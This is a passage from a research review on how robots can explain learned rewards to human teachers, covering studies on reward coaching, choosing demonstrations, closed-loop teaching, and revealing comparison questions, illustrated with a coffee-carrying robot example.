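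Sanneman and colleagues propose that a designer set an acceptable workload, find the complexity it allows, and choose the least distorted explanation at that complexity. This is sensible, but the workload step relies on the weaker half of the evidence. They also warn that the relationship between complexity and workload may not be linear, because people may struggle to interpret an explanation that is too simple. The exact method may be too slow for large problems, though faster approximations exist. It also seems to suit smooth rewards better than irregular ones, which have no natural groups.

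The surveys compared maps only with other maps, so they show that a faithful abstraction beats an unfaithful one, but not that it beats a plain list of weights. The best evidence on that question is still the 2022 comparison, in which the list did better on understanding.

### Telling people only what they are missing

A robot can also shorten its explanation by leaving out what the person already knows. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019) developed a method for this, called Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation (RARE), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*. RARE assumes that a person who makes a poor move is choosing sensibly but doesn't know part of the reward.

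Tabrez and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small grid that has a reward of 10 in one top corner and 100 in the other. If someone heads for the 10, they probably don't know about the 100. The robot reaches this conclusion and acts on it in four steps:

1. It trains a simulated player for each combination of reward components that the person might know. One player knows about both corners, for example, and another knows only about the 10.
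2. It compares the person's moves with what each simulated player would do, and takes the closest match as its estimate of what the person knows.
3. It simulates where the person's current plan will lead, then adds each missing component in turn to see which one would improve the result most.
4. It puts that component into a sentence with a fixed form: if you do this, you will fail at this point, for this reason.

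The robot also has to decide whether the correction is worth an interruption. It states only the most valuable missing component, so the explanation stays short however many components the reward has. But the calculation behind it grows with each added component, from 1,024 possible combinations for ten components to more than a million for twenty. Tabrez and colleagues acknowledge that the method quickly becomes unworkable.

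They tested it with 26 people from a university, all with backgrounds in science or engineering. Each person played a colour version of Sudoku with Sawyer, a robot arm built for manufacturing. The person and the robot filled a six-by-six board with coloured blocks at the same time, each starting from their own side. No colour could appear twice in the same row, and no block could touch another of the same colour, even diagonally. An early choice could therefore make the middle of the board impossible to finish.

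Before placing a block, players had to put it in a staging area and solve a multiplication problem, which gave the robot time to speak. If the block would make the game unsolvable, the robot interrupted. It warned ten people only that the move would lead to failure, and for another ten it also explained which rule the move would eventually break. The remaining six made no mistakes that triggered an interruption.

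Eight of the ten players who received only a warning went on to place a block that ended the game, compared with two of the ten who also received the reason. If the reason had no effect, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time. Tabrez and colleagues had not predicted this difference, since the robot warned both groups before the game-ending move. Players' comments suggested that the warning alone often failed because the move looked fine to them, so they didn't believe the robot. Of the two who ignored a full explanation, one was too absorbed in the game to listen and the other had started to see the robot as a competitor.

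People who received reasons also rated the robot as more helpful than people who received only warnings did (p < 0.009). They didn't rate it as significantly more intelligent (p = 0.225), and there were no significant differences in how sociable the robot seemed. The six uninterrupted players were in that group only because they had played well, so comparisons with them are harder to interpret.

It's less clear that the robot improved anyone's knowledge of the reward. Tabrez and colleagues had taught everyone the rules beforehand and checked their understanding with one-move puzzles. A player who was about to break the row rule probably knew the rule, but hadn't seen that this block would force them to break it several moves later. The robot's sentence may have helped because it predicted the problem, or simply because it gave players a reason to trust the warning. One player reported learning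 to think several moves ahead after the robot helped. The study is good evidence for adding a reason to a warning, but weaker evidence that people need to know the reward, since these players knew the rules and most of them still ran into trouble.

Unlike robot teaching, RARE corrects the person rather than the robot, because it assumes that the robot's reward is complete and correct. If the faulty coffee robot used this method, it would respond to its teacher keeping far from the laptop by looking for the part of the reward that the teacher had failed to grasp. Tabrez and colleagues' implementation can't represent someone who values something the robot's reward leaves out, because it considers only components of that reward that the person might be missing. A learning robot could use the same kind of short, specific sentence, but it would have to present it as its current estimate of the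 reward and let the teacher disagree.

### From the weights to a plan

People who are told a robot's reward directly face the same problem as the Sudoku players. The reward specifies which of two finished trajectories is better, but to predict the robot, they have to find the best of all the trajectories it could take.

This search gets harder quickly as the grid grows. A five-by-five grid has 70 routes between opposite corners that never move away from the goal, and a ten-by-ten grid has 48,620. A person can know the value of every square and still have no practical way to compare so many routes. A robot arm moving through open space has infinitely many. The robot has a planner, a program that searches for the best trajectory, but a person given only a list of weights has to search without one.

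Even in the simplest coffee case, predicting the robot's behavior from the weight takes some arithmetic. With a laptop weight of 0.3, the robot still carries the coffee too close to the laptop in the first of the two rooms described earlier, but behaves as the teacher wants in the second. To find this out, the teacher would have to estimate the clearances of both paths in each room and do the sums, or ask the robot to show which path it would take.

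## The case for showing people what the robot would do

When a robot shows people its best trajectory, they don't have to find it themselves. They still have to work out what the robot would do in other situations, but most people have a lot of practice at this. Someone who sees a neighbour walk ten extra minutes to a cheaper shop learns how that neighbour trades time against money, without either of them putting a number on it.

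Huang and colleagues argue that people need to know a robot's priorities to anticipate what it will do. In their example, a self-driving car has to change lanes quickly before a turn, so it brakes suddenly to merge behind another car. A passenger who knows that the car puts safety well ahead of efficiency will expect the braking, even without knowing its reward weights, while one who doesn't may be frightened.

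Some features are also easier to show than to describe. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of aggressive driving, which is hard to define but easy to recognise when a car cuts in. A robot's behaviour can also be shown when a neural network produces the reward and there are no weights to list. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan suggesting that people understand a robot better when demonstrations accompany a numerical reward. This supports adding demonstrations to the numbers, but not necessarily replacing the numbers with them.

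### Choosing scenes that reveal the weights

A robot that simply goes about its work may reveal very little, so Huang and colleagues have it choose what to show. Their method is a form of algorithmic teaching, in which a program picks examples by predicting what a learner will conclude from them. Here the learner is a person, and the program assumes that the person does inverse reinforcement learning on the robot. It works as follows:

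1. Start with many candidate sets of weights that the person might consider, all equally likely.
2. Take a scene and calculate the robot's best trajectory in it under the robot's real weights.
3. Predict how watching that trajectory would change the person's belief in each candidate.
4. Repeat this for the other scenes, show the one that makes the real weights most probable, and start again from the updated beliefs.

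The program stops after ten scenes, or earlier if no further scene would help. The prediction in step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(ξ₁ | w) × … × P(ξₙ | w)

Here w is a candidate set of weights and ξ₁ to ξₙ are the trajectories the person has seen. P(ξ | w) is how plausible the person would find a trajectory ξ if the robot had those weights, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

The coffee robot shows how much the choice of scene matters. Its weight for the person is 1 and its learned weight for the laptop is 0.1. Suppose a third room has path E, which clears the laptop by 0.1 and the person by 0.80, and path F, which clears the laptop by 0.7 and the person by 0.77.

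| Scene | What the robot does | What this implies about the laptop weight |
|---|---|---|
| First room | Takes A over B | Below 0.33 |
| Second room | Takes C over D | Below 0.2 |
| Third room | Takes F over E | Above 0.05 |

A robot that picks the second and third rooms can narrow the laptop weight to between 0.05 and 0.2 with two examples, and the first room would then add nothing. This is faster than the halving described earlier because the robot has access to the laptop weight and can pick one scene that sets a limit just above it and another that sets a limit just below.

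### Observers who can't measure a trajectory

The third room works only if the observer notices that F passes slightly closer to the person. If both paths look equally far from the person, F looks like the better path, and the observer learns only that the laptop weight is above zero.

A program that assumes exact inference doesn't account for this problem. It sets P(ξ | w) to 1 if the trajectory is the best possible under w and to 0 otherwise, so even a tiny departure from the best trajectory eliminates a candidate. When Huang and colleagues applied this rule to a simulated car, the program chose only one scene. Every other candidate had a best trajectory in that scene that differed at least slightly from the car's, so an ideal observer could identify the car's reward from that scene alone.

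They compared this with approximate models, in which an observer forgives small differences. These models need a measure of the distance d between the trajectory the person saw and the one a candidate would have produced. There are three options:

- The reward-based distance is the number of points by which the observed trajectory falls short of the candidate's best, scored with the candidate's own weights.
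- The Euclidean distance is the average physical difference between the two trajectories, moment by moment.
- The strategy-based distance is zero if both trajectories use the same manoeuvre and infinite if they don't.

The observer can use the distance d in two ways. With a deterministic effect, they eliminate a candidate if d is above some tolerance. With a probabilistic effect, they multiply the candidate's probability by exp(−λd), which never eliminates it entirely. A larger λ penalizes distance more heavily. Two effects and three distances make six combinations, but the strategy-based distance gives the same result with either effect, so there are five distinct models.

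Suppose a car speeds up and merges in front of another car. The numbers below are invented, and the Euclidean observer has a tolerance of 2 metres.

| Candidate weights | What that car would do | Average distance | Exact | Euclidean | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real ones | Merge in front | 0 m | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Slightly more cautious | Merge in front | 0.3 m | Eliminate | Keep | Keep |
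| Much less cautious | Merge in front, far closer | 4 m | Eliminate | Eliminate | Keep |
| Very cautious | Brake and merge behind | 10 m | Eliminate | Eliminate | Eliminate |

A reward-based observer might keep even the very cautious candidate if merging in front scores almost as high as merging behind under that candidate's weights. With a probabilistic effect and λ at 0.5 per metre, the Euclidean observer would multiply the probabilities of the three wrong candidates by about 0.86, 0.14 and 0.007.

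The probabilistic, reward-based model is mathematically the same as the noisily rational model that robots use to interpret people. In that model, the noise accounts for careless demonstrations by the person, whereas here the demonstrations are perfect and the noise accounts for imprecision in the person watching them.

### What people learned from watching a car

Huang and colleagues tested the models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The simulated car drove on a three-lane road with one other vehicle, and the program could choose from 21,216 situations. In the informative ones, the car had to merge near the other vehicle, deal with a slower one ahead or respond to a tailgater. Each time, it had two possible strategies, such as merging in front or behind.

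After watching the examples, participants saw six new scenes, one for each strategy. For each scene, they picked the car's trajectory from four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A correct answer earned points equal to the confidence rating, and a wrong answer lost that many, so people lost fewer points on wrong answers when they reported less confidence. The researchers recruited 191 people and kept the 161 who passed an attention check.

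Most of the approximate models did little better than exact inference. The exception, which combined the Euclidean distance with the deterministic effect, did significantly better (p = 0.025). But it was the best scorer of five, so luck may account for some of its lead, and a standard correction for five comparisons would raise the p-value to 0.125. The reward-based distance did worst, although the overall difference between distances was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). If that pattern is real, the usual model of how people act does not describe well how they interpret a robot.

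To test whether it mattered how the robot chose its scenes, the researchers also showed people random ones. They generated 1,000 random sequences and used an eight-scene sequence of middling informativeness. The best model's examples led to higher scores than the random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The single scene chosen with exact inference seemed to do worse than the random scenes.

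The type of scene made a bigger difference. People did well on strategies they had seen, but if they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. For example, someone who watched the car merge in front tended to think it would always merge in front. The number of scenes a group saw barely correlated with its scores (r = 0.03), but a count that went up when the group saw the right strategy and down when it saw only the opposite one correlated strongly (r = 0.83).

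Huang and colleagues then changed the program so that it added scenes showing any missing strategies once further scenes stopped adding much information. This version beat random scenes (p = 0.049), while one random scene for each strategy did not (p = 0.159). They caution that they did not correct the result for the number of comparisons they made.

The coverage finding casts some doubt on the idea that people learn a robot's trade-offs by watching it. Someone who had inferred how the car weighs safety against speed would expect it to merge in front when there is room and behind when there isn't. These participants often seem to have learned a habit instead ("this car merges in front"). Huang and colleagues accept that inverse reinforcement learning doesn't fully describe how people generalise, and suggest that people may partly copy what they have seen.

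### The alternatives a learner imagines

Two people can learn different things from the same trajectory, because each compares it with what they expected. Lee and colleagues used this to choose which examples to show people. In their main example, a robot delivers a package across a grid, losing 1 point for each action and 3 for crossing mud. It first takes two extra actions to go around a patch of mud. An observer who imagines the direct route can work out that the robot loses at least as many points for crossing mud as for taking two actions.

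That observer might now expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour. The robot therefore shows a scene where going round would take four extra actions, and it drives through the mud because the penalty for crossing is 3 and the penalty for the detour would be 4. An observer who expected the detour learns that the penalty for mud is no more than that for four actions, while one who already expected the robot to drive through learns nothing.

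A counterfactual is the alternative that a learner has in mind. Standard inverse reinforcement learning generates counterfactuals by changing a single action and then following the best route from there. This is quick to compute but can produce strange routes, such as one where the robot starts to avoid the mud and then drives through it anyway. No reward in the example would make that route the best one, and a person is unlikely to imagine it.

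Lee and colleagues instead sample sets of weights that the person might believe, and plan the route that each would recommend. They compare these with the robot's real routes and show the person the real route that would rule out the largest share of the remaining weights. They call this counterfactual scaffolding, after the teaching practice of supporting learners while the work gets harder. They also tried feature scaffolding, which first compares mud with actions, then battery recharging with actions, and then all three together.

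The same reasoning can be used to measure how hard a test question is. The program estimates what share of the weights the person considers possible would lead them to the right answer. The smaller the share, the harder the question. Suppose someone thinks the coffee robot's laptop weight could be anything from 0 to 1. In the second room, only a fifth of that range leads to the right answer, path C, so the question is hard. In the third room, 95% of the range leads to the right answer, path F, so almost anyone would get it right.

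Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people online and kept data from 212. Participants watched five to seven demonstrations in each of three grid games, then tried to draw the best route in six new scenes per game. The difficulty measure worked well. Participants answered 86% of easy tests correctly, 71% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones, and they were less confident on the harder tests.

The chosen demonstrations had mixed effects. Counterfactual scaffolding raised scores on hard tests from 37% to 44%, but lowered them on easy tests from 90% to 83%, with no significant difference overall. People also reported more mental effort. The results for the four separate groups suggest where the loss on easy tests came from:

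| How the researchers chose the demonstrations | Easy tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| One-action alternatives, all features at once | 91% | 39% |
| One-action alternatives, features introduced gradually | 88% | 35% |
| Imagined alternatives, all features at once | 75% | 42% |
| Imagined alternatives, features introduced gradually | 91% | 45% |

Only the people who got surprising examples about every feature at once did badly on easy tests. Those who got surprising examples a few features at a time (feature scaffolding) did as well as anyone, although they reported the most mental effort. Scaffolding had no significant effect when averaged over the other conditions, perhaps because three features are few enough to take in together. The results in the table are a reason to test scaffolding on longer lists of features, which can overwhelm people more easily.

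### Checking what the learner has understood

A program that plans every example in advance can't detect when a learner has fallen behind. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, added tests to the lesson. Their program represents the person's possible beliefs as a cloud of points, each a set of weights. After a demonstration, it gives less importance to the points that don't fit what was shown. If the person draws a wrong route in a test, the program shifts the cloud towards weights that would explain the mistake.

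If the learner sends the delivery robot on a long detour in a test, the program shows the correct route beside their answer, gives another demonstration aimed at the misunderstanding and sets a new test. If they fail again, it keeps testing and correcting them until they answer a test correctly.

The researchers compared three kinds of lesson, with 68 people in each group. One had only demonstrations, another added tests with corrections, and the third used the full loop. All three had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, so the full loop's better results didn't come from giving people more material. Participants then predicted the robot's route in six new scenes in each of two games.

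| Lesson | Average regret | Regret in the harder game |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Full loop | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The full loop lowered average regret by 43% (p = 0.027), with most of the gain in the harder game. The group with tests and corrections but no extra teaching had an average regret of 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either other group, so the experiment can't show how much the model of people's beliefs contributed. Some of the benefit may have come from practice, since the tests during the lesson used the same task as the final test.

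People's ratings of their own understanding didn't differ between the lessons, even though their regret did. In the harder game, people who had tests without extra demonstrations rated the lesson less usable than people who had no tests (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5). Several wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. If a test reveals a misunderstanding, the robot should probably be ready to help correct it.

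Narayan extended this work by asking some people to explain their predictions and others to correct a wrong trajectory based on a common mistake. The study had 39 participants, 30 of whom returned a day or so later for a second test. Neither task had a significant effect on either test. Both groups improved slightly by the second test while the control group got worse, but these differences weren't significant. Narayan estimated that the study needed at least 20 people per group.

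### Showing people a reward learned from their own demonstrations

In the Huang and Lee experiments, researchers set the weights by hand, and participants only had to learn them. Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, studied a reward that the robot had learned from the people watching it. Twenty-six staff and students at Monash University taught a simulated robot to cross a grid with two goals. They had to guide the robot to a preferred goal if it could get there within a limited number of moves, and otherwise to the other goal. The robot had a 20% chance of slipping sideways on each move, which made the demonstrations noisy.

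Teachers gave five demonstrations per round. The robot then inferred a reward by inverse reinforcement learning, with a separate feature for every square. In half of the conditions teachers got no explanation, and in the other half they watched five rollouts after each round. These rollouts were like the one Merker and colleagues showed some teachers before a correction, but here the software chose them to reflect how often the robot succeeded and failed. Both groups also saw the percentage of squares from which the robot would reach a goal. Teaching stopped when this percentage passed 95%, or after ten rounds.

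After the first and last rounds, teachers predicted the robot's next move from five squares and its final destination from another five. The average numbers of correct answers were:

| Prediction | First round, no rollouts | First round, rollouts | Last round, no rollouts | Last round, rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next move | 1.54 | 2.31 | 3.31 | 4.00 |
| Destination | 1.90 | 3.30 | 3.90 | 4.80 |

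All four differences between the groups were significant, although a processing error removed six people's destination answers. The first-round scores show that teachers know little about what they have just taught. People who had just given five demonstrations, and had seen no rollouts, averaged 1.90 correct destinations out of five, while guessing among the three options (either goal or neither) would give 1.67.

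Rollouts also helped people teach. Every robot whose teacher saw rollouts reached 100% performance, and these teachers needed fewer demonstrations. Without rollouts, six people used all ten rounds, and four of them still fell short of 100%. One gave up because the performance figure wasn't changing. A teacher who saw rollouts realised that the robot wouldn't learn the whole task from demonstrations on one side of the grid. Gu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Sena and Howard, in which teachers improved when they saw the robot start from places that revealed how well it generalised, but not from places they had already taught or had chosen themselves.

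Despite these gains, the two groups didn't differ significantly in their ratings of how well they understood the robot, how satisfied they were with it, how well they taught it or how mentally demanding the task was. Each person experienced only one condition, so they had nothing to compare it with. People who saw rollouts were more certain of their final predictions about destinations, which were 96% correct, but not of their other predictions.

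This is the most direct evidence that showing behaviour can help a teacher, but it isn't strong evidence that the teachers learned the reward. Each square had its own feature, so nobody could use what the robot learned about one grid to predict what it would do on another. A teacher could do well by remembering which areas the robot handled badly. For the performance score, a run also counted as successful if it ended at any goal the teacher had demonstrated, so a robot could score 100% and still go to the less preferred goal when it should have gone to the other. The journal version, *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration* (2025), describes the benefit as a better ability to predict the robot's goals and actions, whereas the earlier abstract called it user understanding.

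The participants weren't typical household users either, since 85% rated their robotics experience at 4 or more out of 7. The study compared rollouts only with no explanation, so we can't tell whether they work better than a sentence that names the neglected side of the grid.

### Whether people infer a reward at all

Algorithmic teaching can go wrong if people don't reason as the program expects. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) considered that people might imitate instead of inferring rewards, by finding the most similar example and predicting the same action. They chose one set of examples for each way of reasoning, then gave each of 147 participants one of the sets and asked them to predict an agent's actions in new situations.

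Some participants saw a simulation of HIV treatment with the disease and drugs disguised. Of these, 78% described looking for similar cases, and only one described anything like inferring a reward. The group predicted 45% of actions correctly with the examples meant for imitators, but only 33% with the examples that were best in theory for conveying a reward. Guessing would give 25%.

On a simple grid of coloured squares, 27% of people described inferring what the agent wanted, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. The people who inferred a reward did much better (66% correct against 27%), and the choice of examples made no difference. Narayan found a similar pattern in written explanations from 25 participants. The 15 who wrote mostly about rewards and costs tended to predict better than most of the others. This kind of reasoning may help, or people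 who are good at these puzzles may prefer it.

Lage and colleagues suggest that people fall back on imitation when a domain is unfamiliar. A new owner of a household robot might therefore start by imitating and later begin to infer rewards, so the best examples to show them would change. When several people watch together, a single demonstration may not be able to teach them all if they learn differently enough, as Lopes and Melo show in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (2019). To handle differences between learners, a robot could keep several models of how a person learns and choose actions that allow for its uncertainty about which is right, as in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019).

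### When people don't know the features

Most of this research either assumes that people know which features matter to the robot or tells them. Huang and colleagues assume it, and leave establishing that common ground to future work. Lee and colleagues told participants the features in both of their studies, so people had to infer only the weights. These experiments tested a combination of telling and showing. Even telling people may not be enough, because some participants on Lage's grid thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions had explained that it responded only to colour.

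An accurate demonstration can mislead an observer who doesn't know which features the robot uses. Suppose an observer in the third room doesn't know that the coffee robot measures its distance from the laptop. They see it take path F, which passes slightly closer to the person than path E. If distance from the person is the only feature they know about, they have to conclude that the robot made a mistake, gives that distance no weight, or is rewarded for carrying hot coffee near people. More demonstrations of the same trade-off would only make them more confident in the wrong conclusion.

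*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) analyses this problem mathematically. In one example, five squares in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, but the learner can recognise only the middle one. An expert goes to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the two best squares. The learner sees only that the expert avoids the middle, so it might go to the left-hand end, where the rewards are worst. If the expert instead moved between the middle square and the one to its right, the learner might still pick the wrong side, but would lose much less.

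Haug and colleagues define a quantity called teaching risk, which limits how much reward a learner can lose despite matching the expert on every feature they know. If the learner simply lacks some of the features, it is

teaching risk = √(sum of the squared missing weights) / √(sum of all the squared weights)

The risk runs from 0, when the learner is missing nothing that matters, to 1, when the learner is missing everything that matters. They prove, under some technical assumptions, that if the risk is above zero, the best behaviour will look imperfect to the learner, however the learner weights the known features. Demonstrations alone then can't guarantee that the learner will do well. They propose teaching the learner the missing feature that reduces the risk most, and then demonstrating. In simulations this worked consistently better than teaching features at random, but they didn't test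 it on people.

This suggests that a robot explaining a learned reward should name the features before showing any behaviour. Choosing which features to name is harder when the learned reward is wrong. For an observer who doesn't know about the laptop, the teaching risk is 0.71 under the weights the teacher intended, but only 0.10 under the coffee robot's learned weights, because the robot hardly counts the laptop. The robot can calculate only with the learned weights, so it would mention the laptop last.

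## The case for explaining through the questions the robot asks

When a coffee robot asks its teacher to choose between paths A and B, which pass the laptop at different distances, an attentive teacher can see that the robot is asking about the laptop, however little weight the robot gives it. Someone who answers ten comparison questions watches twenty trajectories. If the robot picks those trajectories according to what it has and hasn't learned, it may not need to explain itself separately. Its questions also change with every answer, whereas a list of weights or a set of rollouts soon goes out of date.

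People draw conclusions from a robot's questions whether or not anyone designed them for that purpose. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, argue that standard robots mislead their teachers for this reason, because they choose questions only for what the answers will tell them. In their main example, a person wants a robot to carry dishes close to the table, so that they won't break if they fall, and to stack them. The robot has already learned where to stack the dishes, but doesn't know how high to carry them. It could ask several kinds of question:

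- **Informative.** One trajectory stays low and stacks the dishes, while the other stays high and leaves them unstacked. The answer tells the robot about height, but the person will probably think that it hasn't learned to stack.
- **Revealing.** Both trajectories stack the dishes, but one starts low and then goes high, while the other does the reverse. The person can see that only the height is in doubt. The average height is the same, though, so the answer tells the robot nothing.
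- **Informative and revealing.** Both trajectories stack the dishes. One stays low throughout, and the other goes high before coming down to the stack.

### Predicting what a question will convey

To find questions of the combined kind, the robot needs a model of how people interpret what it shows them. Habibian and colleagues build one in four steps:

1. The robot starts with its belief, which is its current probability distribution over the weights.
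2. It plans the best trajectory for each plausible set of weights, and calculates the mean and spread (standard deviation) of each feature across those trajectories. The means describe what the robot would do if someone put it to work now, and the spreads show which parts of the task it is unsure about.
3. It estimates what the person believes about this summary. The model assumes that people remember the last few questions and expect the trajectories in them to have roughly the same means and spreads as the summary.
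4. It chooses the question with the highest value of

information gain + λ × the person's belief in the true summary

Information gain is how much the robot expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights. λ sets how important it is for the robot to be understood, and at λ = 0 the robot chooses questions only for their information gain.

The assumption in step 3 has a formula:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

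Here z is a summary the robot might have, and μ_Q and σ_Q are the means and spreads of the features across the trajectories in question Q. The double bars mean that the differences are squared and added up. For the dishes, Habibian and colleagues suggest a summary in which stacking distance has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0, and height has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. With invented numbers for the trajectories, the three questions compare as follows:

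| Question | Stacking distances shown | Average heights shown | Match with the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Revealing | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Informative and revealing | 0 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1 |

The combined question matches best, even better than the one meant to be purely revealing, because equal average heights show no spread. In this example the robot can inform the person without giving anything up. The two aims conflict more when the robot is nearly certain, because the best match for a spread of zero is the same trajectory shown twice, and a choice between identical trajectories teaches the robot nothing. Habibian and colleagues prove that if the person answers consistently, information gain shrinks towards zero, so the robot gradually moves from informative questions to revealing ones.

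Clear questions also have a drawback that the dishes example doesn't show. If two trajectories differ in only one feature, the answer shows which direction the person prefers but reveals little about how strongly. Suppose the coffee robot shows two paths that are equally far from the person, and the teacher picks the one farther from the laptop. This only confirms the robot's existing estimate that the laptop weight is positive. To learn that the weight should be 1 and not 0.1, the robot needs a question like A against B, where the teacher must give up some clearance from the person to gain some from the laptop, but that question makes the robot look unsure about both the person and the laptop.

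Habibian and colleagues first tried the method on 100 simulated people, who each answered 20 questions about a robot arm and a car. The robot that chose questions to be both informative and revealing learned as fast as the one that chose only informative questions, and it conveyed what it had learned as well as the one that chose only revealing questions. Purely informative questions conveyed no more than random ones, and the robot learned about as slowly from purely revealing questions as from random ones. But the simulated people interpreted questions with the same formula the robot used to choose them, so the simulations couldn't show whether real people reason this way.

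### What people infer from the questions

To test the formula on people, the researchers surveyed 50 online participants. A robot arm moved across a table, and the features were its height, its distance from a ball and whether it finished above a bowl. Participants learned what the features were, watched six sets of three questions, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot understood each preference. In half the sets the robot was unsure only about height, and in the other half it was unsure about height and the ball. In both cases, participants rated the features the robot was unsure about lower than the others (p < 0.001).

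The survey used only revealing questions, so it shows that people can interpret well-chosen questions, but it doesn't show whether other questions mislead them. A follow-up with 50 people found no detectable difference between the robot conveying everything in each question and conveying one feature at a time (p = 0.66). Habibian and colleagues expect that showing everything at once may stop working with more than three features.

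Ten people then tried both informative and combined questions in person while teaching a Fetch robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects onto shelves. For each task, they answered eight questions of each kind, with "I don't know" as an option. They found the combined questions easier to answer, more revealing about what the robot had learned and better focused on particular parts of the task. All three differences were significant.

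At the end of each session, the robot played back the trajectory it had learned. People's ratings of how well it matched their preferences didn't differ detectably between the two kinds of question (p = 0.233). This is encouraging, since making the robot clearer might have made it learn less, but ten people are too few to establish that it learned equally well. The analysis also appears to treat repeated ratings from the same people as separate observations, which would make the significant differences look more certain than they are.

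Researchers are still working on making questions easier. In a study of 25 people, *CRED* (2026) used a new way of generating comparison questions, and participants found these questions easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding. Before the questions, Merker and colleagues add a sentence that names the underspecified feature.

Some of the people who taught the Fetch arm didn't know which part of a question to focus on. If one trajectory had the right height but failed to stack the dishes, and the other stacked them at the wrong height, the researchers expected people to choose based on whether height or stacking mattered more to them, but some found this confusing. Habibian and colleagues now suspect that a robot should vary one preference at a time when its questions are meant to gather information. This would make answering easier, but the coffee robot would have trouble learning how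 much the laptop matters compared with the person.

### Noticing what is missing and deciding when to stop

Another ten people took part in a study of what teachers do with this understanding. In a sorting task, the robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to place it at the front or the back. The researchers prevented it from learning which cup to pick up, whatever people answered. After twelve questions, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well it had learned each preference.

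People gave middling ratings to all three preferences when the robot asked informative questions, including the two it had learned. When it asked combined questions, they recognised that it had learned the preferences for the shelf and the position but not the one for the cup. The difference between the two kinds of question was significant for all three preferences (p < 0.001).

The same people also taught the robot to stack dishes, and could stop whenever they thought it was ready to work alone. It usually needed between two and four answers. People who got informative questions never felt confident enough to stop, so they answered all twelve. With combined questions, they stopped after about six. They therefore answered roughly two to four unnecessary questions instead of eight to ten. (One participant kept changing their preferences, so it was unclear when that robot was ready.)

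This is the best evidence for explaining through questions, because it measures a decision that teachers of real robots have to make. But the robot did learn the stacking task, so stopping earlier was usually the right choice. As the robot becomes more certain, its questions converge on what it has learned, even if that is wrong. If the coffee robot were certain of its low laptop weight, both paths in a question might pass close to the laptop. A teacher who noticed the problem couldn't correct it by choosing either path, and one who didn't might conclude from the similar paths that the robot was ready. The sorting task doesn't settle how people would react, because there the robot failed to learn a preference rather than becoming confident in a wrong one.

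The study also compared questions only with other questions. It didn't test a robot that listed what it had learned, or one that played its best trajectory before people decided whether to stop. Either might have worked as well as the combined questions, with much less planning.

### Proposals with and without reasons

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, tested whether people benefit from an explanation in addition to a robot's proposals. They designed a computer game in which a player directs three robot scouts across a dangerous, mostly hidden map of 400 squares. The scouts have four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. The player knows what percentage of the total value each goal is worth. The scouts initially assume 25% for each and must learn the real percentages during the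 game.

In each round, every scout proposes a route and the player accepts or rejects it. The scouts learn from these answers by assuming that players tend to accept routes that suit their own priorities. They also assume that players are trying to teach them, so they consider why a player chose one combination of answers over the other seven.

Yuan and colleagues faced a conflict much like the one between informative and revealing questions. The most informative proposal is often the one the scouts are least sure about, but making it can cause them to look unreliable and hide what they have learned. The researchers therefore had the scouts propose whatever plan currently seemed best. If all three proposed routes ignored suspicious devices, a player who cared about devices should realise that the scouts had the wrong priorities.

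The analysis covered 135 students in three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also got a brief reason for each route, for example that it was among the top 1% for saving time. The third got fuller explanations that also described what a route would sacrifice and how the scouts' priorities were changing. Players regularly used sliders to estimate the scouts' current priorities. Yuan and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated.

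| Measure | Routes only | Brief reasons | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the scouts' estimate and the player's real priorities (τ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Change in how well players estimated the scouts' priorities | None detected (p = 0.776) | Improved (p = 0.002) | Improved (p = 0.007) |
| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

Players who saw only the routes knew no more about the scouts' priorities at the end than at the beginning, even though the researchers had chosen this kind of proposal to reveal those priorities. This seriously weakens the idea that a learning robot needs no separate explanation. The result is weaker evidence against the questions that Habibian and colleagues designed, because each scout offered a single route, so players never saw two trajectories that differed only in what the robot had yet to learn. Players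 also had far more to keep track of than someone watching a robot arm stack dishes.

The brief reasons helped the scouts learn, perhaps mainly by helping players judge the routes rather than understand the scouts. A quarter of the way through the game, scouts were already learning more from players who got brief reasons than from players who saw only the routes. Yet the first group's estimates of the scouts' priorities were not detectably better until the end. On a partly hidden map, a player who wants to save time may not realise that a route is fast until a scout points it out.

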